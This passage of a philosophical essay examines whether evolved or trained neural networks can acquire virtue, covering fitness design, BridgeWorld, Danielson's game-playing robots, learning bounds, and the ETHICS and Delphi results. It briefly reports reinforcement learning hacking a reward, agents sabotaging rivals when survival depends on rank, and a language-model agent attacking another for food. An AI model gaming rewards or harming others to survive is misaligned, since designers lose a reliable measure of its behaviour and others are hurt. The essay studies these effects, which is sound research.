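|---|---|---|
| Cases in agreement with the label | 19 | 18 |
| Connections | 30 | 5 |
| Fitness as accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fitness as accuracy minus 0.005 per connection | 0.80 | 0.875 |

If fitness is accuracy alone, A wins. Howard and Muntean mention that simplicity and speed can be added as conditions of the evolutionary process. One way to do this is to subtract a small penalty from fitness for each connection. With a penalty of 0.005, A loses 0.15 and B loses 0.025, so B wins. The two would tie at a penalty of 0.002. If the penalty is too high, a network that permits everything can win. For example, if twelve of the twenty cases are permissible, such a network with no connections has an accuracy of 0.6 and beats B once the penalty exceeds 0.06.

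Some penalty is statistically justified, because a network with thirty connections can easily overfit twenty cases. But the penalty also has moral consequences. At 0.005 per connection, ten connections count against a network as much as one wrong verdict, whether that verdict is about a stolen pen or a murder. Favoring simple networks also works against exceptions, which often take extra connections to represent. This is uncomfortable for Howard and Muntean, who are sympathetic to particularism. If the case that only A gets right is a genuine exception, the penalty has selected the network with less practical wisdom.

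"Optimizing each" of many problems makes the choice harder. Suppose network C gets all ten cases about honesty right but only six of ten about kindness, and network D gets eight of each. Both total 16. If honesty counts double, C wins by 26 to 24. If each network is judged by its lower score, D wins by 8 to 6. The idea of evolution gives no reason to prefer one of these rules. Even a single case can be hard to optimise, as in Stenseke's example where compassion calls for silence and honesty calls for telling a painful truth.

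In all these examples, fitness gets its moral content from the training labels. As long as it does, evolution is only another way to fit the classifier from the first stage. It may produce a better fit, perhaps by escaping a local minimum or finding wiring that nobody thought of. It may also lead to a different network than training would, and two networks that agree with every label may give different verdicts on new cases. But nothing in the procedure selects between those networks on moral grounds.

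Moral information beyond the original labels can enter only through the score. For example, a panel could watch each network handle new cases and decide which networks should reproduce. The population would then learn something from the panel that was not in the labels.

Howard and Muntean's claim about autonomy has a similar problem. Stenseke quotes their claims that evolution gives the agent "more moral autonomy" and that successive generations are "gradually more independent", and objects that they confuse moral autonomy with the independence of a trial-and-error process. I think the comparison with animal breeding supports him. A breeder of sheepdogs may know nothing about the genes that make a dog good at herding, and the dogs may surprise her, but she still decides what they are bred for.

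### Is the search too expensive?

Stenseke makes two objections to the second stage. The first is that evolving weights, wiring and learning functions together is a search problem of "infinite dimensionality", which in effect requires infinite computing resources. He therefore calls the project practically infeasible, although he grants that NEAT has given promising results in limited applications.

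A search through an infinite space can still end. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but someone who counts up from 1 reaches a multiple of seven after seven steps. NEAT's search space is infinite because a network can always acquire another unit. Similarly, though, NEAT starts with small networks and adjusts a finite number of weights at any given time. Whether it finishes quickly depends on whether a small network is good enough.

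A task on the scale of the twenty cases above takes little computation. A population of 150 that evolves for 100 generations needs 15,000 evaluations. With twenty cases each, that makes 300,000 verdicts and, if every network has thirty connections, about nine million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. If a panel of people had to watch each network for ten minutes, the same run would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The time required therefore depends much more on how the designer measures fitness than on the number of dimensions.

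Until recently, most researchers doubted that evolution could also work on very large networks. Earlier experiments that searched the weights directly used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues needed a population of only 30 to search all the billions of weights in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Those colleagues included Miikkulainen, who had helped to invent NEAT.

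Their method makes 30 copies of a model and adds a little random noise to every weight of each copy. Each copy then attempts the task and receives a reward. The method combines the results into one new model:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ(Zₙ × εₙ)

Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, α sets the step size, and Zₙ is the copy's reward relative to the others, positive if it did better than average and negative if worse. If copies with a slightly higher value of some weight tend to do well, that weight goes up. The method needs no backpropagation because it doesn't identify which part of an answer was wrong. It also saves memory by storing only each copy's random seed, which it can use to regenerate the noise.

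Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve such a model with rewards. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Best result with reinforcement learning (%) | Result with evolution strategies (%) |
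|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolutionary method did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, though by only about two percentage points on the 1B model. Poor tuning of reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain the difference, because it was tuned separately for each model, while the evolutionary method used the same settings throughout.

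These results are strong evidence that a search over a huge number of dimensions can work. They don't show that Howard and Muntean's whole plan would take a practical amount of computation. The models had already learned a great deal of language and arithmetic, so the search could start close to a good solution. Howard and Muntean also want to start from trained networks, but theirs would be trained only on lifeboat cases. And Qiu and colleagues kept the wiring fixed, while Howard and Muntean want to evolve the wiring and the learning functions as well. Evolving general moral competence from almost nothing may still take too much computation, but the amount of computation is no longer a reason to dismiss evolutionary search over large networks.

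### Why the fitness objection remains

Stenseke's second objection is more serious. He argues in both papers that excellent moral agents might fail to appear even with infinite computing resources, because evolution is highly random and Howard and Muntean's definition of fitness is equivocal.

Randomness alone would not be a problem if resources were infinite. Suppose the networks have a maximum size, their weights have a fixed number of decimal places, and mutation can turn any network into any other. If the algorithm also never discards its best candidate, the probability that it has found a network with the highest possible score approaches certainty over time. With a clear measure of fitness, luck affects only how long the search takes, so the objection depends entirely on the measure.

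Anyone can check whether a Countdown expression uses the right numbers and comes to 950, but there is no comparable check on whether H should have admitted a swimmer. In the example of networks A and B, unlimited computing power would let us find the most accurate network, or the best network under a penalty of 0.005, but we still wouldn't know which of these we should want. If the labels are prejudiced, a more efficient search will only find a prejudiced network sooner.

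Evolution may be less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit mistakes in the measure. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tends to "hack" a reward, scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, unless the designer adds a further penalty. Their evolutionary method kept to reasonable behaviour when they trained models to be concise. They think this is because it improves the average score of many slightly different models. A trick that works only with very precise weights fails for most of these models, so it adds little to the average.

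Averaging over the models could protect a moral agent from narrow tricks, but not from a broad flaw in the labels. If the labels approve of returning escaped slaves, nearly every model can score well by approving of it too, and averaging then reinforces the mistake.

The same question applies to Stenseke's own agents, which learn by pursuing a goal that their developers choose. He acknowledges that this raises the question of whether the chosen values are justified. He leaves the content of the goal open, partly because a care robot and a self-driving car might need different ones. His goals are at least explicit, so other people can examine them and object. Researchers who evolve networks could allow the same scrutiny by publishing their fitness function and explaining why it rewards what it does.

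A designer who rewarded networks for surviving and reproducing would still have to decide which of the evolved agents were good, because survival scores don't measure goodness. A defender of evolution might reply that it produced moral agents in our own case without anyone choosing a moral measure of fitness. But natural selection, which favored ancestors who left descendants, produced swindlers and torturers as well as people who give their kidneys to strangers.

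## What happens when agents evolve in a simulated society?

When survival determines which agents reproduce, the designer does not have to label their actions as right or wrong. If cooperation helps agents survive, something like virtue might evolve without being taught. Researchers have tried this with agents that play simple games and with simulated islanders that risk drowning to find food. They have also evolved neural networks to keep the hero of an adventure game alive.

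### Danielson's robots

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore always scores higher by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

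Players who meet repeatedly can punish a defection in the next round, which makes cooperation easier to explain. Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, wanted cooperation even between players who meet once, and built moral robots that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games. His robots were programs that could test one another before they chose. Four kinds of player show how this changes the game:

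- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- A defector always defects.
- A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player will cooperate in return and would not put up with a defection.

Each row below gives a player's points against the four kinds, using the payoffs above.

| Player | Unconditional | Defector | Conditional | Reciprocal | Total |
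|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

If the four kinds of agent start with equal shares of a population and reproduce in proportion to their points, the next generation is about 17% unconditional cooperators, 22% defectors, 28% conditional cooperators and 33% reciprocal cooperators. As the unconditional cooperators die out, the defectors are left with no one to exploit and soon die out too. The conditional and reciprocal cooperators remain, earning 3 points from everyone they meet.

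The winner of this small tournament is not an attractive character, since it treats well only players that would retaliate and exploits the one player that would never harm anybody. Danielson followed his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A Moral Monster?".

In 1998, he turned to genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by swapping and changing their parts. A conditional cooperator might be the program "if the other will cooperate with me, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If a mutation changes the last word to "cooperate", the result is an unconditional cooperator. Among conditional cooperators this mutant earns 3 points like everyone else, so selection does not remove it. But once these mutants make up more than half the population, a defector earns more than 3 points on average and can spread. A reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators, so it earns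 more than 3 points as soon as there are any. This keeps their numbers down, which protects the other cooperators from defectors.

Danielson's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* reports that simulations of this kind commonly favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism. It also explains that evolution does not pick out a single morality because infinitely many strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are equilibria, meaning each is rational to follow if enough others follow it. Many reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure, so Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, went on to study reciprocal cooperators in competition with each other.

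Danielson's claim that conditional cooperation is rational depends on how accurately players can identify each other's strategies. Suppose half a population are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. Conditional cooperators recognise each other in nine meetings out of ten and otherwise both defect. If they mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability q, they score 1.9 − 0.5q points on average, while defectors score 1 + 2q. Conditional cooperators do better only if q is below 0.36. Game theorists can also object that players who inspect each other's programs are no longer playing the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which one-off cooperation remains irrational. In his encyclopedia entry, Danielson acknowledges that in his early work he expected ethics to solve problems that are considered impossible in game theory, and that later work by others lowered these expectations.

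### Life in BridgeWorld

Danielson's players exchange points, while the agents in Stenseke's BridgeWorld, a simulation with five islands, must eat to survive. A hundred agents live on the central island, where no food grows. Food grows on one of the other four islands at a time, and its location changes every four cycles. In each cycle, every agent crosses a bridge, collects food if it chose the right island, returns and eats. An agent starts with five units of energy and can store up to ten. A successful trip adds 1.25 units and a meal uses one. An agent with less than one unit at mealtime starves, and every outward crossing carries a 10% chance of falling into the sea.

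The agents face three dilemmas. One agent may ask another where the food is, and the other can tell the truth or lie. An agent in the water calls for help, and those crossing the same bridge can attempt a rescue or ignore the call. A hungry agent may beg another for food, and the other can give it 1.25 units or refuse.

Honest directions matter a great deal because an agent needs four units of food every four cycles, and one that chooses islands at random until it finds the food will get only about 2.4 on average. If every agent knew the location from the second cycle onwards, each would get about 4.1.

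Each agent's courage, generosity and honesty are represented by numbers from −1 to +1. This follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between a deficiency and an excess, such as cowardice and recklessness. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and gives food if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the "stream level", a random number between −1 and +1 drawn for each fall. Stenseke notes that his honesty scale, from deceitful to truthful, is unconventional because Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement.

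A rescue succeeds if a second random number is higher than the stream level. If not, both agents drown. When every number in the range is equally likely, an attempt at stream level s succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2. Averaging over all the streams that a lone passer-by with courage c would enter gives these results for each fall:

- The swimmer survives with probability (1 + c)(3 − c)/8.
- The rescuer dies with probability (1 + c)²/8.
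- The difference, or net number of lives saved, is (1 − c²)/4.

| Courage | Attempts a rescue | Swimmer saved | Rescuer dies | Net lives saved per fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | never | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| −0.45 | 27.5% | 23.7% | 3.8% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| +1 | always | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In this simulated world, courage has a golden mean at exactly 0. On balance, a completely reckless population saves no more lives than a completely cowardly one.

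### How the islanders learn and reproduce

Each time an agent responds to another, it checks whether its action served its goal, which Stenseke calls its eudaimonic type. He tested three goals. The selfish goal is to keep food and avoid drowning, with no preference between lying and telling the truth. The praise-and-blame goal is to get praise from other agents, which they give for rescuing, sharing and telling the truth. The third goal combines selfish and selfless aims. All the agents in a run have the same goal.

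If the action served the goal, the relevant number moves further from 0, and if it didn't, the number moves back towards 0. The learning rate is 0.1. For example, if each correction is a full 0.1, a selfish agent's generosity drops from 0.2 to 0.1 when it gives away food. After a few such corrections, the agent stops giving.

If this rule were applied literally, praising an agent for a rescue could make it more timid. An agent with a courage of −0.2 will still attempt a rescue in a calm stream rated −0.5. If others praise it, the rule would move its courage further below 0. The program may avoid this, because the learning function also receives the action the agent took.

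In some runs, agents could also learn from exemplars. Each agent was paired with a random other agent, and copied all three of that agent's numbers if it had the same goal and had achieved it more successfully.

A new agent replaces each one that dies. It has a 5% chance of being a mutant with random numbers. Otherwise, each of its numbers is the average of its parents' numbers, and the two parents are chosen at random. For example, parents with a courage of −0.4 and 0.6 have a child with 0.1. Children apparently inherit the values their parents have learned. Averaging makes agents more alike, because it halves the variance in each generation if parents pair at random. After a few generations, mutants supply most of the remaining variety.

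### Which society had the fewest deaths?

Stenseke ran each condition ten times for 1,000 cycles. These are the mean death rates and their standard deviations across the ten runs:

| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution without learning | 2.452 | 0.508 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 |
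| Praise and blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 |
| Selfish-selfless hybrid | 1.843 | 0.033 |
| Selfish-selfless hybrid, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 |

Stenseke's graphs divide the number of deaths per cycle by five, and these figures seem to be on the same scale. About ten of the hundred agents fall into the sea each cycle, and selfish agents learn not to rescue anyone, so their society must have at least about ten deaths per cycle. Its figure of 3.037 is too low to be the actual number, but multiplying it by five gives a plausible 15. If so, agents live between five and eleven cycles on average, depending on the condition.

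The rescue formula helps explain the ranking. Even if every agent had a courage of 0, ten falls would cause about 7.5 deaths, or 1.5 on the scale of the table. The hybrid societies came fairly close to this. Praise pushes agents towards reckless rescues, and at a courage of +1 there would be ten deaths per ten falls, the same as if nobody helped. The praise-and-blame agents probably did better than the selfish ones mainly because they shared food and told the truth about where it was.

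Evolution without learning lowered both courage and generosity. In one run, average courage after 1,000 cycles was −0.45 and average generosity was −0.28. Stenseke explains that the most self-sacrificing agents are more likely to die and so reproduce less. This pressure is strong, since in the table of rescues an agent that lowers its courage from 0 to −0.45 cuts its own risk per call from 12.5% to 3.8%, while the loss of the lives it no longer saves falls on others. Courage did not fall all the way to −1, partly because mutants have an average courage of 0, which keeps raising the population's average.

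Lying brings the liar no food, so selection has almost no direct effect on honesty. This may be why the runs without learning varied so much. Averaging makes the agents' honesty values converge, and nearly all agents lie if those values happen to settle just below 0 or tell the truth if they settle just above it. Praise and blame removed most of this variation but did not clearly improve the average, which differed from the average under evolution alone by 0.234, only about one and a half standard errors.

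Exemplars helped the hybrid agents slightly and made the other two societies worse. This makes sense because an exemplar is whoever has best achieved the shared goal. Among selfish agents, that is likely to be someone who ignored many cries for help, and among agents who seek praise, it may be a reckless rescuer who has been lucky so far.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024) varied the greed of agents in Sugarscape, a well-known artificial society, and found that entirely selfless and entirely selfish societies collapsed in most instances. This supports the idea that a society needs a balance between selflessness and selfishness.

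### What the islanders lack

Stenseke's general model allows for large "virtue networks", the parts that hold the virtues, but in BridgeWorld each is a single threshold. Courage responds to the state of the water, but generosity doesn't respond to circumstances at all. An agent with a generosity of 0.1 therefore gives away its last meal, while one with −0.1 refuses a starving neighbour even when its own store is full. A small network that took both agents' reserves as inputs could learn to share only when the giver had food to spare.

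The formula for begging also appears to contradict its description. An agent begs if this "beg factor" is higher than 0.2:

beg factor = (1 − reserve / maximum reserve) × (generosity + 1)/2

Stenseke writes that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg, but the printed formula makes selfish agents less likely to beg. At half the maximum reserve, a selfish agent with a generosity of −0.6 has a beg factor of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and doesn't beg, while a generous agent with 0.6 has a beg factor of 0.4 and does. Replacing "generosity + 1" with "1 − generosity" would match the description. If the error is only in the printed formula, the results are unaffected. If it is also in the program, generous agents received more help than Stenseke intended, which would have weakened the selection against generosity.

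### Is BridgeWorld consequentialism in disguise?

Someone might object that the model is just consequentialism with learning added, because outcomes train the virtues. Stenseke replies that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces its actions. For example, an islander who hears a cry for help compares its courage with the stream rather than calculating how many lives an attempt would save.

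This is a good answer if consequentialism means choosing each act by its expected results. But some consequentialists judge character traits by their results, and they could accept everything in BridgeWorld. Stenseke compares his societies by death rate, which the agents never know. He concedes that such a crude utilitarian measure may ignore equality, freedom, respect and justice. For example, a society that forced its least popular members to make every rescue could have few deaths and still be unjust.

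He also rejects the objection that the model's conditional rules, such as attempting a rescue when courage is high enough, make it a form of deontology. He argues that the dispositions are meant to produce behaviour that suits the context when such rules don't apply. This describes his general model better than BridgeWorld, which uses fixed thresholds. He does not claim that virtue ethics is fundamentally superior to its rivals, and he would prefer a hybrid that also respects important rules and considers outcomes.

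### Survival in an adventure game

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) describes a text adventure played by three kinds of agent. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote each scene, offered four actions, and decided which actions the hero would survive. Two of the agents were Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so they can represent uncertainty. NEAT evolved one, and a gradual method called stochastic variational inference trained the other. The third agent was GPT-4o itself.

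The networks estimated the chance of surviving each action and chose accordingly. They played 500 scenes at each of three danger levels (2, 5 and 8 out of 10), with a round of training or evolution after each set. They then played 300 test scenes across the danger levels.

NEAT's fitness measure was how well a network predicted survival in earlier scenes, using this loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

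Here p is the predicted chance that the hero survives, and y is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if he lives and 2.30 if he dies. Evolution therefore selected networks for how well they predicted GPT-4o's labels of whether the hero lived, not for surviving anything themselves.

GPT-4o also scored the ethics of each action, guided by a list that rated values from 0 to 100. Love scored 100, honesty 92, courage 75, indifference 40, fear 30, and cruelty and selfishness 0. The networks received past scores as part of their input but got no reward for ethical choices.

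Waldner and Miikkulainen report that all three agents chose less ethically as danger increased. The correlation between danger and ethics was −0.883 for GPT-4o and −0.738 for the network trained by variational inference, both statistically significant. For the evolved network it was −0.937, but with a p-value of 0.227, so a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 23% of the time if danger made no difference.

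It is harder to say what caused the decline. The instructions to GPT-4o said that ethical choices should generally be harder to reconcile with survival at higher danger levels, and the scenes it wrote followed this pattern:

| Danger level | Mean ethics score of actions that led to survival | Mean ethics score of actions that led to death |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

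At level 8, an agent that wanted only to live would have to act less ethically. The scoring adds to this effect because Waldner and Miikkulainen designed it to give self-preserving behaviour low scores. For example, someone who runs from a burning house out of fear scores lower than someone who watches with indifference. Comparing each choice with the average score of the four available actions would help separate the agents' preferences from the effects of the game's design.

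The networks also may not have learned to survive. A network that always predicted a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 per prediction. The evolved network's average losses were between 2.0 and 8.0, and the other network's were between 1.3 and 1.8. If these are averages per prediction, both networks did worse than constant 50% predictions would have. GPT-4o did better, with losses of 0.44 to 0.58, but it was playing a game it had written.

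Among the evolved networks, fitness had almost no correlation with ethics in any of the three rounds (−0.026, 0.026 and 0.031), so the best forecasters were about as ethical as the worst. This supports the conclusion that selection favoured neither ethical nor unethical networks, but not Waldner and Miikkulainen's stronger suggestion that selecting for survival inherently makes unethical behaviour more likely.

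### What does survival reward?

Selection for survival favours whatever behaviour keeps an agent alive under its society's rules, so a small change to the rules can favour different behaviour. In the simulation in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents gather resources for team projects, and every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Because survival depends on rank, reducing a rival's contribution is as useful to an agent as increasing its own, and sabotage becomes rational. If the overseer instead eliminated any agent that contributed less than a fixed amount, agents would have no such reason to harm each other.

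Scarcity doesn't always make agents attack each other. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a language-model agent that chose to attack another when its energy was critically low and no food was in sight. In many other trials, the agents searched for food together until it ran out and they all died. Repeated selection in such a world would not favor these groups for cooperating to the end.

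Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse the general problem mathematically. In their example, every copy of an agent chooses in each generation between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the rest, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual chance of reproducing, but if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

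The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule. If each successful copy leaves two offspring, this mixture grows by about 21% per generation on average, while an even split doesn't grow at all. So selection can preserve good conduct even when it is usually a disadvantage. But the population in this example keeps the rule only one time in five, and a person who told the truth that rarely wouldn't be considered honest.

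Selection can also produce full compliance, but only if the environment never rewards breaking the rule. Brennan and colleagues stress that a badly designed environment can shape an agent towards undesirable behaviour as effectively as a good one can towards desirable behaviour. In a test environment that rewards only the task, the population that ignores the rule grows fastest, and the designer cannot tell from its record what it will do elsewhere.

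## Would more moral data and larger networks change the result?

The systems described so far were tiny. Guarini trained his network on 59 cases, and each islander's courage in BridgeWorld was a single number. Since 2020, researchers have trained networks with billions of weights on more than a million moral judgements, and these networks can classify everyday situations described in plain English. If the early models lacked only data and size, the large ones should come much closer to virtue.

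### How many cases are enough?

Learning theory gives a number of training cases that is certain to be enough under certain conditions. Let |H| be the number of rules the learner could end up with. Let ε be the highest error rate we will accept on new cases, and δ the risk we accept of getting a worse rule than that. If the learner finds one of these rules that fits all its training cases, the following number of cases suffices:

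m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In the proof, a bad rule is one with an error rate above ε. Such a rule agrees with a randomly drawn label with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the training cases is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

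Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each case, and ε and δ are both 0.05. One learner considers only conjunctive rules, such as "an act is wrong if someone dies and no lives are saved". For each feature, such a rule requires it to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Another learner considers every way of sorting the 1,024 possible cases into right and wrong.

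| What the learner considers | Cases that suffice with 10 features | Cases that suffice with 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conjunctive rules | 280 | 500 |
| Every possible classification | 14,256 | about 14.5 million |

The figure of 14,256 is larger than the number of different cases because random draws repeat some cases and miss others. It is also a high estimate. If all the cases were equally common, about 3,070 draws would cover 95% of them on average, and the learner could memorise those.

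In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) use this formula to ask whether anyone could prove that a machine had learned to act morally. They conclude that this is possible given a large supply of correctly labelled cases and a set of rules that includes the right one, but they admit that meeting these conditions may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. They call m a lower bound on the number of cases, but it is actually a sufficient number, and they grant that far fewer may be enough in practice.

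### What the learner has to assume

If the second learner has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 cases, nearly 17 million classifications still fit every label it has seen. Each of the 24 remaining cases counts as right in exactly half of these classifications and wrong in the other half, so the labels alone give no reason to prefer either verdict. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this point by showing that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible rules.

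The first learner needs only 280 cases because it assumes that morality has a simple form. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, no conjunctive rule can accept jokes at dinners and sober remarks at funerals while rejecting jokes at funerals and sober remarks at dinners, however many remarks the learner is trained on.

The formula also has to change for ordinary networks, because their weights can take infinitely many values, which makes |H| infinite. The usual replacement for |H| is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the learner can give every possible combination of labels. For a single unit with two inputs, it is three. With four points, there is always some combination the unit cannot produce, as with the jokes and funerals. The number of cases that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so a more flexible network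 needs more cases unless something else limits the functions it can learn.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies these ideas to virtue by asking how many labelled examples of courage a machine would need to recognise courage in new acts. He thinks the main obstacle is justifying the moral assumptions that make learning possible, more than the amount of computation. For example, a designer might assume that courage depends only on how much danger people face and how calmly they face it. Her network would need fewer examples, but it would count a burglar who stays calm in danger as brave. Moral philosophers dispute whether such a burglar is brave, and the designer would have settled the question before training began.

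Shaw and colleagues propose another test in case a proof of correctness is out of reach. Many agents learn from one another, and each adjusts its moral views towards those of the agents it trusts:

ẋᵢ = −Σ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is agent i's view, ẋᵢ is how fast that view changes, and αᵢⱼ is i's trust in agent j. If two agents rate taking bribes at 0.2 and 0.8 and trust each other equally, both end up at 0.5. Agents also lose trust in other agents whose actions they see as wrong. In a town where nearly everyone takes bribes, the agents would converge on taking bribes and stop listening to the one that refuses. Shaw and colleagues could accept this, because they ask only that machines largely abide by the morals of their society, but a virtuous person sometimes has to do better than her neighbours.

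Theory predicts little about very large networks. By the formula, a network with 11 billion 16-bit weights would need about 2.4 trillion cases, more than a million times as many as anyone has collected. Yet networks of this size do generalise, and Stenseke notes that researchers still can't rigorously explain why. So we have to look at the results of training them on moral data.

### A test of virtue words

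*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. The virtue part is closest to Howard and Muntean's interests because it concerns traits. Paid workers each chose two traits and wrote a scenario for each, making the two scenarios differ only slightly. Other workers added traits that the scenario did not show, giving each scenario five traits for a network to accept or reject. In one pair, a clerk gives a woman too much change. "Dishonest" fits if she knowingly leaves with it, and "honest" fits if she returns it at once.

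A network gets credit for a scenario only if it judges all five traits correctly. Someone who guessed at random, accepting each trait with probability 0.2, would succeed about 8.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). The hard test in the table below consists of the examples that remained after Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the data to reduce misleading cues.

| Model | Virtue test (%) | Hard virtue test (%) |
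|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Averaging the words, ignoring their order | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3, given only a few examples | 18.2 | 9.5 |
| BERT-base | 33.1 | 8.6 |
| BERT-large | 40.6 | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 53.0 | 25.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 64.1 | 37.8 |

Far more capable models have since replaced every one in the table, but the scores show that scale helped. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but learned from about ten times as much ordinary text before its moral training. The extra text raised the score from 40.6% to 53.0%, even though it was not a collection of moral verdicts. Recognising honesty in a shop, for example, requires general knowledge, such as what a clerk is and that change is money.

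The strict scoring understates the best network's accuracy on the ordinary test and obscures its weakness on the hard one. If the network's five answers were independent and equally difficult, its 64.1% on the ordinary test would mean it got about 91% of single answers right, and its 37.8% on the hard test would mean about 82%, close to the 80% a program would get by rejecting every trait.

A perfect score would not establish that a network understood honesty. Like the fearful shopkeeper, the woman who returns the change may only be worried that a camera recorded her. The scenario doesn't mention her reasons, but the expected answer is still "honest". The item therefore gives credit for inferring a virtue from one action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reckless. "Wise" is listed as one of the wrong answers, but an Aristotelian, who thinks that full honesty requires practical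 wisdom, might accept both traits and lose the point.

The dataset also leaves out most of the cases in which a wise person would stand out, because Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their workers disagreed, to keep the labels reliable. They kept about a thousand contentious cases to test separately whether a network was less certain about these than about clear ones. On this test, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, their three networks scored 58%, 69% and 56%. The lowest score was from ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best virtue scores. Knowing which virtue word fits a clear case seems to be a different ability from noticing that a case is hard.

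### A million and a half more judgements

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, was trained on far more moral data. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started with a language model that had 11 billion weights and was already trained to answer common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. A user types a situation, and Delphi returns a short verdict. Its verdicts are that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

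Holists about reasons would hope for this behaviour, since the same act gets different verdicts in different contexts. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests it further with 259 situations that add context to simple acts. Whenever people's judgements shifted, Delphi's shifted in the same direction. Delphi's shifts matched people's in both direction and size 74.5% of the time.

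On Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues trained it on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples, it reached 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for the full set. A thousand times as much moral data therefore cut the error rate roughly in half, from 13.1% to 6.8%, but most of Delphi's ability must have come from what the language model had learned before it was trained on the Norm Bank.

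The kind of example also mattered. In another comparison, one version learned only from simple acts, such as "speaking", and another from a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture scored 89.7%, against 87.1% for the other, even though its training set was seven times smaller. This suggests that a larger version of Howard and Muntean's lifeboat data would benefit more from cases in which context changes the verdict than from many repetitions of simple ones.

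The 2025 paper also reports scores for general-purpose models from OpenAI. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison does not show how the models of 2026 rank. The scores also may not measure moral ability very well. When the researchers gave GPT-3 some sample cases, its score rose to 82.8%, above GPT-4's. A few samples can show a model what sort of answer the crowdworkers tended to give, but they can hardly teach it right from wrong. A newer model could disagree with the Norm Bank because its moral judgment is either worse or better than the crowdworkers'.

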